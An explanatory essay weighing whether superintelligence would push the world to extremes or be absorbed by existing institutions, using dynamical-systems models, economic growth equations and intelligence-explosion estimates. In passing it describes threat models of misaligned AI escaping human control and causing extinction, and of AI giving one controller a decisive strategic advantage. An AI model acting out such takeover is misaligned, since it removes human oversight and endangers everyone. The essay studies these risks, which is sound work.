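# Would Superintelligent AI Lead to a Stable Compromise or to an Extreme Outcome?

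## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, and the people who expect it disagree about the kind of world it would bring. Some think it would push humanity to an extreme, either vast and lasting success or ruin. Others think that markets, law and elected governments would absorb it, slowly and with some pain, as they absorbed steam power and electricity. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by words like "stable" and "chaotic", which have exact meanings in mathematics and looser ones in conversation.

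In one version of the year 2060, people vote, earn wages and sue each other in courts much like today's. AI does a great deal of the work, incomes have risen, and politicians still argue about tax. In the other version, the outcome is extreme, and either medicine has ended most disease or there are no people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe both extremes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that enough scientific progress could cure cancer and the diseases of ageing, but that a reckless rush to superintelligence would kill everyone. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) sort the scenarios they discuss along a similar range, from "AI doom" to "post-scarcity".

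The question is whether anything like the familiar 2060 could last once superintelligence exists. Humans need not run everything in that world. A compromise outcome is a lasting arrangement in which humans and AIs, or rival human groups, each keep a share of resources and control. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* predicts a similar outcome even for AIs with the wrong goals, because powerful agents often end up cooperating or staying out of each other's way.

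Many of the economic arguments are about transformative AI, which is a weaker condition than superintelligence. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An argument about one may not hold for the other.

### Three claims that travel together

Someone who predicts a particular version of 2060 is usually making three claims at once, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. The claim of an *unstable transition* is that small early differences grow until they decide where the world ends up. The claim of *two-peaked outcomes* is that nearly all the possible final worlds are either excellent or nearly worthless, so the probability distribution over how good they are is bimodal, with two separate peaks and little between them. The claim of *lasting institutions* is that markets, courts and elections continue to govern.

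Suppose that several AI developers are almost level, and that a lead of a few weeks lets one of them overpower the rest and rule permanently. That transition is about as unstable as a transition can be, and it ends elections, but how good the resulting world is depends on what the ruler wants, which could be nearly anything. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses the example of a permanent dictator to argue against Dichotomy, its name for a strong form of the two-peaks claim. It argues that the value of such a society could lie anywhere between the worst possible and the best. The takeover need not involve extinction either. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that even a superintelligence without misaligned goals of its own would let whoever controls it defeat all opposition.

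Suppose that every country hands its government to AI administrators, on a slow schedule that no shock can change. Whether the administrators feed people or starve them depends on a feature of their training that engineers fixed years before. The distribution of possible outcomes has two peaks, even though the process is steady, and the old institutions disappear in both cases.

The easiest case to picture is one in which institutions last but the other two claims are false. AI spreads through the economy as electric motors did, and some countries manage it better than others. A sensible forecast then has a single peak, centred on outcomes somewhat better than the present.

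The contrast between the two versions of 2060 hides other ways the claims can combine. An extreme outcome can preserve familiar institutions. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a civilisation of humans and AIs spread over countless planets, with an economy almost nobody today would recognise, that still allocates goods through markets and governs itself democratically. In the reverse case, people are materially well off but AI or a small unelected group controls humanity. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does not count such a future as good, though a reader who cares only about health and income would place it near the top of the scale. The terms "extreme" and "middling" therefore mean little unless we specify what the scale measures.

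### Equilibrium, stability and basins

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the system returns after a small push, and unstable if any small push carries the system further away. A pencil balanced on its tip is at an unstable equilibrium.

A standing person is a better model for most of this debate. The body always sways a little, and the muscles keep correcting it. Physics Today's *Modeling human balance* (2010) describes this in terms of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies anything that changes over time by fixed rules. The upright position is an attractor, a state towards which the system moves. The leans from which the person can recover make up its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. A person who leans past the edge of the basin falls to the floor, which is another attractor. María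 Zakynthinaki and her colleagues, who studied judo athletes among others, found that four measurements describe that edge: how far someone can lean forwards, backwards, left and right and still recover.

Stability therefore depends on the size of the push. If a person has recovered from a hundred nudges, we know the basin is wider than those nudges, but not whether the person would recover from a shove. Goldstein and Salib point out that liberal institutions have already survived the Industrial Revolution, electrification, the atomic age and the digital revolution. That record puts a lower limit on the width of the basin. The two sides dispute whether superintelligence is a push of the same size.

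Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on forecasting, distinguish two kinds of tipping point. In N-tipping, a random disturbance throws the system out of its basin, as a shove can knock over a standing person. In B-tipping, a background condition changes slowly until the layout of attractors itself changes. If the person is drinking, each glass narrows the range of leans they can recover from, until upright is no longer an attractor and an ordinary sway is enough to make them fall. A sudden seizure of power with the help of AI would resemble N-tipping, while the piecemeal replacement of workers, officials and voters' influence would resemble B-tipping. An observer watching only for sudden disturbances would miss the second kind.

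### Two small equations

Let *x* stand for the state of the world, with 0 for a compromise outcome and +1 and −1 for the two extremes, and let d*x*/d*t* be the speed at which *x* changes. Consider this rule:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³

The system rests wherever the speed is zero, which happens at −1, 0 and +1. At *x* = 0.1 the speed is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, so *x* rises away from 0. At *x* = 1.1 the speed is 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, so *x* falls back towards 1. The negative side mirrors the positive one, so the middle is an unstable equilibrium and the two extremes are stable equilibria.

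A world that starts at exactly 0 stays there. A world that starts at +0.01 reaches about +0.07 at *t* = 2, +0.48 at *t* = 4 and +0.83 at *t* = 5, and one that starts at −0.01 reaches −0.83 at *t* = 5. Early calm is weak evidence here that the middle is stable, because an observer at *t* = 2 would find either world still within 0.1 of it. The push needed to send the world to the opposite extreme also grows steeply, from slightly more than 0.01 at the start to more than 0.83 at *t* = 5.

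The contrasting rule is

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*

Here the world moves back toward 0, the middle, from any starting point, and it moves faster the farther away it is. A world displaced to 0.83 is back to about 0.006 after five units of time. Goldstein and Salib have something like this restoring force in mind when they say that Marx could not "solve for the equilibrium". He saw real pressures, such as falling wages and concentrating capital, and projected them forward, but he did not foresee the responses they would provoke, including the welfare state.

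A single equation with one adjustable number, *r*, can describe both kinds of world. In d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*³, when *r* is negative, the only equilibrium is the middle, *x* = 0, and it is stable. When *r* rises above zero, the middle becomes unstable and two new stable equilibria appear, at plus and minus the square root of *r*. Mathematicians call such a change in the layout of equilibria a bifurcation, and they call this one a pitchfork because of the shape of its diagram. A large part of the dispute over superintelligence could be described as a disagreement about whether advanced AI moves *r* above zero. Nobody has measured *r* for human society, and the equation helps state the disagreement clearly but is not evidence for either side.

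The two extremes in d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ also have basins of equal width, a symmetry that real arguments lack. An unstable middle does not require it. Under the rule d*x*/d*t* = (*x* − 0.9)(1 − *x*²), the tipping point is at 0.9, and 95% of the starting points between −1 and +1 lead to −1. People who agree that no middle course can last may still disagree completely about the odds. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list of estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct after losing control of superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives 50% and Yudkowsky more than 95%. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly treat human survival after a rush to superintelligence as a niche scenario, which would place a rushed transition well inside the basin that leads to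 ruin.

### Chaos in the strict sense

Writers on AI often call the coming transition chaotic. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic systems as deterministic (nothing in them is random), nonlinear, and sensitive to their starting conditions.

The usual example is the logistic map, which biologists have used as a crude model of an animal population from one year to the next. The next value of *x* is *r* times *x* times (1 − *x*), where *x* runs from 0 to 1. With *r* = 2.5 the population settles at 0.6 from almost any start. With *r* = 3.2 it ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. With *r* = 4 it never settles and almost never repeats. Here are two runs at *r* = 4 whose starting values differ by 0.001:

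| Step | Start 0.300 | Start 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The gap doubles on average at each step, although it shrinks at the third. Ten doublings multiply 0.001 by 1,024, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and after that the first run can't be used to predict the second. The average rate at which neighbouring paths separate is the Lyapunov exponent. Durstewitz and colleagues give the standard test for chaos, which is that at least one such exponent is positive and the system stays within bounds.

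The everyday use of "chaotic" overlooks the words "within bounds". The logistic map looks wild, but *x* always stays between 0 and 1 and never settles at either extreme. The Society for Chaos Theory notes that chaotic attractors are themselves stable, despite being popularly associated with unpredictability. In weather, a familiar example, nobody can forecast three months ahead whether it will rain in Madrid on a given afternoon, but July there is still hot. The rule d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ does the opposite. Starting points of +0.01 and +0.02 drift apart for a while but both end up at +1, so knowing which side of zero the world began on is enough to predict where it will finish.

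People who call the AI transition chaotic usually mean this last kind of behaviour, in which the paths diverge and leave the middle empty. "Diverging" is the better word, because a strictly chaotic world would be hard to predict but could stay within familiar limits indefinitely. For example, nobody might be able to predict who would win an election, but elections would still take place every four years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, make a related point in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that "normal" does not mean predictable, since powerful technologies have always had unpredictable social effects.

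### Two-peaked forecasts of a steady world

A forecast with two peaks looks like a description of an unstable world. It may describe nothing except the forecaster's ignorance.

Suppose a forecaster scores future worlds from 0, for existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), to 100. She thinks the score depends entirely on whether alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, is easy. She expects a score of about 90 if it is easy and about 5 if it is hard, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her average is 47.5, a score she considers nearly impossible. Her forecast has two peaks because she doesn't know how hard alignment is, not because she thinks history is unstable. In her view, the difficulty of alignment is a fixed fact about mathematics and engineering, and in either case history follows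 a single course and returns to it after a small disturbance.

A second forecaster believes the world follows the rule d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³. He knows that it starts very near the middle, and his uncertainty about the starting point is a single narrow peak around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. By *t* = 8, the rule has split that peak in two, with more than 98% of the probability above +0.5 or below −0.5. His forecast now looks much like hers, but its two peaks were produced by the process from a single starting peak.

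The two cases respond differently to new information. If she learns whether alignment is easy, one of her peaks vanishes. Telling him that the world began within a hundredth of the middle removes neither of his, because he already knew that and needs a far finer measurement. A small early push can also decide the outcome in his world, but not in hers. Instability can exist without a two-peaked forecast, since anyone who knows that the world has already reached +0.5 under his rule should expect only +1.

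Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of two-peaked belief. They write that if they turn out to be wrong about AI, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, because their account and the superintelligence account rest on different ideas of how technology causes social change. This is uncertainty about which theory is true, and it can arise even if neither theory contains an unstable process. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI to be governable in its median effects, with a risk of something far worse in the tail. That forecast has a single peak with a long thin tail, so it is not bimodal, which would require substantial probability at both ends. The tail may still matter enormously if it includes extinction.

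### Who holds which view

The instability view is that advanced AI pushes the world away from any middle course and towards an extreme. Its best-known source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divided all outcomes into two broad categories, a division that Wait But Why (2015) popularized. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, the economist Growiec (2024) calls transformative AI "a filter for the human civilization". Amadori and colleagues divide the instability view into two doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of what it builds, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

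The persistence view is that existing political and economic institutions will adapt to advanced AI and keep governing its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they predict that change will take decades and that people and organisations will stay in control. Goldstein and Salib think the view also holds for the far future, provided that the institutions change, perhaps radically, to include AIs as new participants. Amadori and colleagues call the broad family of such positions the replacement doctrine. They place the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen in it, along with essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both expect very fast progress in AI.

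## Whether accelerating growth makes the transition unstable

If economic growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, small early differences widen, and simple algebra gives a date at which output becomes infinite. No real economy will reach infinite output, but the algebra is useful because it makes the claim of an unstable transition precise. It expresses the claim using a number that economists can try to measure and that AI might raise.

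### Growth that feeds on itself

Let *Y* be the world's yearly output, measured as a multiple of its starting level, and suppose it grows by this rule:

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, which is *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, output grows at the constant rate *a*. If *b* is below zero, the growth rate falls as the economy gets bigger, and if *b* is above zero, it rises.

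To solve the rule, divide both sides by *Y*^(1+*b*) and integrate over time. With *g* for the growth rate at the start, the result is *Y*^(−*b*) = 1 − *bgt*, or

*Y* = (1 − *bgt*)^(−1/*b*)

When *b* is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(*bg*) years, and output becomes infinite. With growth of 3% a year and a *b* of 0.5, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The table shows three economies that all start with 3% growth.

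| Years | Output, *b* = −0.5 | Output, *b* = 0 | Output, *b* = 0.5 | Growth rate, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 300% |

For the first 20 years the three are hard to tell apart. Accelerating growth also magnifies head starts. Suppose two countries each follow the *b* = 0.5 rule and one begins 1% richer. Under steady growth it would stay 1% richer, but under this rule it is about four times as rich as the other after 66 years. This is one way a small lead could become a decisive strategic advantage.

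So far the economy can only go up. A small change to the rule produces an unstable equilibrium of the kind a balanced pencil has. Machines wear out and people forget skills, so subtract a term for decay:

d*Y*/d*t* = 0.02*Y*^1.5 − 0.02*Y*

At *Y* = 1, growth and decay cancel, so output stays constant. An economy that starts at 1.1 reaches infinity after about 307 years, while one that starts at 0.9 has shrunk to 0.21 by then and keeps shrinking. If the exponent were 1 instead of 1.5, there would be no tipping point, because the ratio of growth to decay would be the same at every level of output.

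### Twelve thousand years of output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a rule of this kind to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His estimate for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. His figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion. The early numbers are mostly educated guesses about population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence before 1800 and output grew only as fast as population.

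An accelerating curve fits these figures very well, while steady growth fits them badly because doublings that once took millennia now take decades. The curve has a slope corresponding to a *b* of about 0.56 and goes to infinity in 2047.

Forecasts like this have a poor record. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

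Roodman built a stochastic model to account for events such as plagues and lucky inventions, hoping that adding chance would soften the prediction that output explodes to infinity. In the model, random shocks push output off its course, and later growth starts from wherever the shock left it. He ran it thousands of times. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. Real history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, which is a good fit. But when the model starts from the level of output in 2019, the median year of explosion is still 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is 1 in 10^69.

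That last number describes the equation and should not be read as a probability about the world. Roodman's own tests show where the equation fails. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the runs. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the model had all the earlier data. So the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than a smooth law of acceleration allows. Since 1990 the errors have gone the other way, with four readings in a row that were low relative to the model. On the fitted curve, output in 2019 should have been growing by more than 6% a year, but it had only doubled since 2000, a rate of about 3.7% a year. Keeping *b* at 0.56 and starting from that slower rate moves the date when the model's output becomes infinite from 2047 to the late 2060s.

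### What the infinities are a sign of

Roodman illustrates the economic cause of the acceleration with a toy economy, in which one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double labour, capital and skills. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. They also invest in research and double their technology, so the same inputs yield twice as much, and output rises to four units a year.

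The next generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1 and grows from 2 to 6. Tripling the ordinary inputs triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, so output rises from 4 to 36. One more round takes it to 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary steady growth. Technology makes the difference because everyone can use an idea at once, so a better idea raises the yield of all the other inputs.

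Standard growth theory avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. In Robert Solow's model, that rate, say 1% a year, is set by forces outside the model, as is the growth of the labour supply. The economy then settles into constant growth whatever its starting point, so steady growth is a stable equilibrium. Roodman objects that this assumption gives a society's wealth no effect on its rate of invention, although richer societies plainly spend more on research. Once he lets output be invested in technology and labour on the same terms as in factories, the stable path disappears, and every input either explodes in finite time or decays towards zero.

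Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. In physics, when an equation predicts an infinite quantity, it has usually been applied outside the range where it works, and a factor that was once too small to matter has become important. One such factor here is delay, because inventions take time to spread, and an economy that grows in steps of finite length can become very large but not infinite. Another is the supply of natural resources. When he adds a stock of resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up, the take-off comes a thousand years earlier, but it exhausts the stock and output crashes. He hopes this is unrealistic, and notes that his equations hold people's behaviour fixed, whereas real people would change what they did as resources ran short. He concludes that a system that grows faster as it gets bigger has no stable middle state,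 and thinks it might spike, plunge or do some of each.

Roodman's evidence for acceleration comes from 12,000 years of rough data, but the possibility of collapse comes from an assumption about resources that he added himself. His work is therefore better evidence that the world will leave its present course than that ruin is one of the two possible outcomes.

Growth may also have stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas. In the last century or so, richer people have had fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that growth in the United States has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, computers and the internet.

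AI could restore the link between economic output and the supply of labour. If machines can do workers' jobs, an economy can use its output to build more machines, much faster than population growth ever added workers. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

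### AI that improves AI

Many AI researchers worry about a much smaller feedback loop, inside the companies that build AI. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress in AI could explode while the rest of the economy still grows at 2% a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the condition for this. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

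Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Their rule is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The number β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The number λ measures how much an increase in research effort adds, given that researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which is the same accelerating rule as before with λ − β in place of *b*.

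Progress therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. This *r*, which is unrelated to the one in the pitchfork equation, is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If *r* is 0.5 and the AI workforce doubles, software gets 1.4 times better. That makes the workforce 1.4 times larger than it would have been, so software improves by a further factor of 1.2, and the gains keep shrinking. If *r* is 1.5, the same initial doubling improves software by a factor of 2.8, then by a further 4.8, and the gains keep growing.

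*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the most widely used estimates of *r*. Its central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the average of these estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and the infinite series of doublings would end after about 19 months if *r* stayed constant. However, *r* must fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

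Those central values are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a loop that fizzles out. The raw data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort, which misses work in neighbouring fields. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a handful of techniques whose benefits appear only at large scale. If so, part of the gain credited to research came from having more chips, and *r* would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Other gaps could make the estimate too low. For example, most studies leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

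Chips may also matter because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an explosion requires both *r* > 1 and that extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. The paper's limited data suggest that software progress alone can't cause an explosion if researchers must test ideas at close to the size of the largest current models, but that it can if small experiments tell them enough. How large the experiments must be is probably the most important open question about the narrow loop, and companies that run such experiments every day could do a lot to settle it.

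Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50%. It gives about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80% for one in which AI also builds more chip factories. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, though they say guesswork significantly influences their results. Chan and colleagues judge that AI companies have not yet crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration but are probably approaching it.

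### Fast growth without infinity

Even if *r* is well above 1, the smooth equations exaggerate growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes Roodman's remark about delay precise. It defines the generation time as the time an AI system takes to design and train its successor. If every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each multiplies capability by a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the multiples. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations keep getting shorter, for instance if the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, for a total of four years.

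Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, because some steps need a minimum of physical time. A leading company's largest training runs, for example, can take three months or more. So he expects growth in four phases. Capability first rises at a steady percentage rate set by human researchers. The rate then climbs as AI takes over the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth continues at a steady but much higher rate, until capability levels off at some ceiling.

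This removes the infinity but gives little reason to expect the world to stay between the extremes. In Ord's account, the world still leaves its present path, goes through a period of rising growth rates, and ends at a plateau of capability that may be far above human ability. That capability could bring the end of disease or the end of humanity, and a growth equation doesn't show which. Accelerating growth is therefore relevant to whether the transition is unstable, but it leaves open whether the outcomes cluster at two extremes.

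### How weak links slow the explosion

The strongest economic case for a slow transition starts from the observation that the weakest step in a process limits what the whole process can produce. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model economic output as the joint result of many essential tasks. People or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper than people.

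How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The case σ = 1/2 works like a journey in two equal legs. If each leg takes an hour and someone makes the second one instantaneous, the journey still takes an hour, so the average speed has only doubled. Likewise, if a task accounts for a share *s* of all costs and machines become infinitely good at it, with everything else unchanged, total output is multiplied by

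(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With σ = 1/2, infinitely good software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1%. If machines became infinitely good at half of all the work people are paid for, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3. But this result is sensitive to σ, and output would more than triple with σ = 3/4 and be infinite with σ = 1.

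They have two kinds of evidence for a low σ. First, studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should overstate σ because they include the effect of automating new tasks. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. When something becomes much more abundant and its share of income falls, other things must be limiting output.

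The 2% figure covers only the tasks that software already does and assumes it takes on no new ones. People who expect explosive growth expect software to take over tasks that people do now, and Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that this is where growth comes from. According to their accounts for US business since 1950, machines have improved at the average automated task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they had, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

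In their forecasts, the list of automated tasks therefore grows. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback with a number, Φ, which plays the same role as *r* in the AI loop. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes even with a constant population.

The model has two versions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, and Φ is 0.95. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the second, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, and Φ is 2.06, about twice the threshold for explosive growth. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential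 tasks always need a person. Even with feedback this strong, the last weak links take about four decades to disappear. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk include a newer run of the fast version, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

This gives the persistence view considerable support. Forty years is long enough for several elections and a change of generation, and slow adoption by firms and governments could stretch it further. But the model does not show that the present is stable. In the slow version, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at the jobs they have left. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth ends up at 19% a year, with Φ at 0.95. The three paths are indistinguishable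 for the next 75 years, so someone who saw nothing alarming in the growth figures in 2090 could infer almost nothing about which future was coming.

### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the economist's model and the AI researcher's expectations differ partly because the model contains nothing specific to AI. Coey was responding to an earlier version of the work, in which the central forecast had incomes 4% above trend by 2040. Jones's slides from February 2026 show that forecast and include no fast scenario.

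Coey first objects that research in the model improves all tasks by a fixed formula. In reality, automating a task that limits the whole economy's output would be very profitable, so inventors would go after the weak links first. Jones's own slides include the premise of this argument, that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

He also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that specifically improves AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model separate research sectors that feed into one another. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere produces an explosion within six years. The simulation is simple, and they add that the result holds under bottlenecks only if automation advances fast enough,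 which Jones and Tonetti doubt.

Coey also objects to the numbers taken from the past. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would change how quickly ideas get harder to find. Even a small change could matter, because the slow version is so close to the threshold. Jones and Tonetti use −2 for the parameter that links existing ideas to new ones, and raising it to about −1.8 would push Φ past 1. The explosion would still be slow to arrive, since Φ would be barely above the threshold, but the economy's long-run outcome would be different.

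Coey's last two suggestions are about workers. The first is that AI agents could be counted as a separate kind of labour that investment can multiply, which would relieve the shortage of people. The second is that machines could make people better at the remaining human tasks instead of replacing them, which would raise the 0.5% a year that limits growth when some tasks always need a person. He admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

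One can also accept the model's equations but reject the dates it predicts. The low elasticity slows growth only while people, whose abilities improve slowly, are doing the scarce tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Past machines did one thing each, so engineers had to automate such tasks one by one, and the historical data show that many took decades. A robot that could learn new physical jobs about as well as a person would make it possible to automate many of the remaining tasks at once. The data could not have captured this change, because the series end between 2017 and 2023. Energy and raw materials would still be weak links in such an economy, but machines could work on improving their supply.

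Jones fairly replies that people have expected this before. Self-driving cars were completing desert races in 2005, and more than 20 years later they have still not replaced most drivers. But his measurements are weaker evidence than this history. To estimate the share of tasks firms had automated in each decade, he and Tonetti asked a chatbot to list the tasks in each industry and label them, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the chatbot reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. An error in that direction would make future growth slower than they forecast. A much smaller change than the gap between those two estimates would move the explosion by decades, so the dates deserve little confidence on either side.

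### Slow benefits and fast harms

The weak-links argument is much less reassuring if AI can change the world quickly while the economy grows slowly. An AI system could far exceed people at programming, persuasion or military planning while output grew by 2% a year, because output would still depend on work that those abilities don't cover, such as calming a dementia patient or rewiring a house. The narrow loop inside AI companies could finish before economists saw any effect in the national accounts.

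Jones argues from his own model that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, they may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain, while improving one does little to strengthen it. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a criminal could use to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The same equation that puts the gain from infinite software at only 2% of output implies that losing most software would reduce output by much more. With σ = 1/2 and everything else held fixed, losing 90% of the economy's software would cut output by about 15%, and losing 99% would cut it by two-thirds. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, losing 90% would halve output. Real firms would find ways around some of the damage, but this would take time.

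Biology has a similar asymmetry. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. Defence therefore depends on weak links that attack may avoid. Jones's forecast of slow growth is thus compatible with a catastrophe in the 2030s, while the economy is still growing at about 2% a year.

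## Whether the present is a passing stage between extinction and lasting safety

Roodman's model of growth has no stable middle state. An older argument leads to a similar conclusion about civilisation as a whole, without a growth equation. Humanity cannot come back from extinction, and a civilisation that was advanced and secure enough might be just as permanent. Any state between those two has some chance each year of turning into one of them, so eventually it does. Superintelligence raises that yearly chance, so the in-between period ends sooner.

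### From four futures to a balance beam

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sorts long-run futures into four families. The first is human extinction. The second is recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps falling and recovering. The third is a plateau, in which technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level. The fourth is what Bostrom calls posthumanity, in which technology or wealth reaches a level that would radically change the human condition, for example by making lives last many centuries.

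Recurrent collapse and the plateau both keep civilisation within a narrow band, and he argues that it is hard to stay there. An endless cycle needs a cause of collapse that brings down every advanced civilisation but never kills everyone. A permanent plateau needs something that stops technological progress everywhere. If people chose to stop it, every country and every underground movement would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. He allows that a plateau might last longer under a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to preserve itself.

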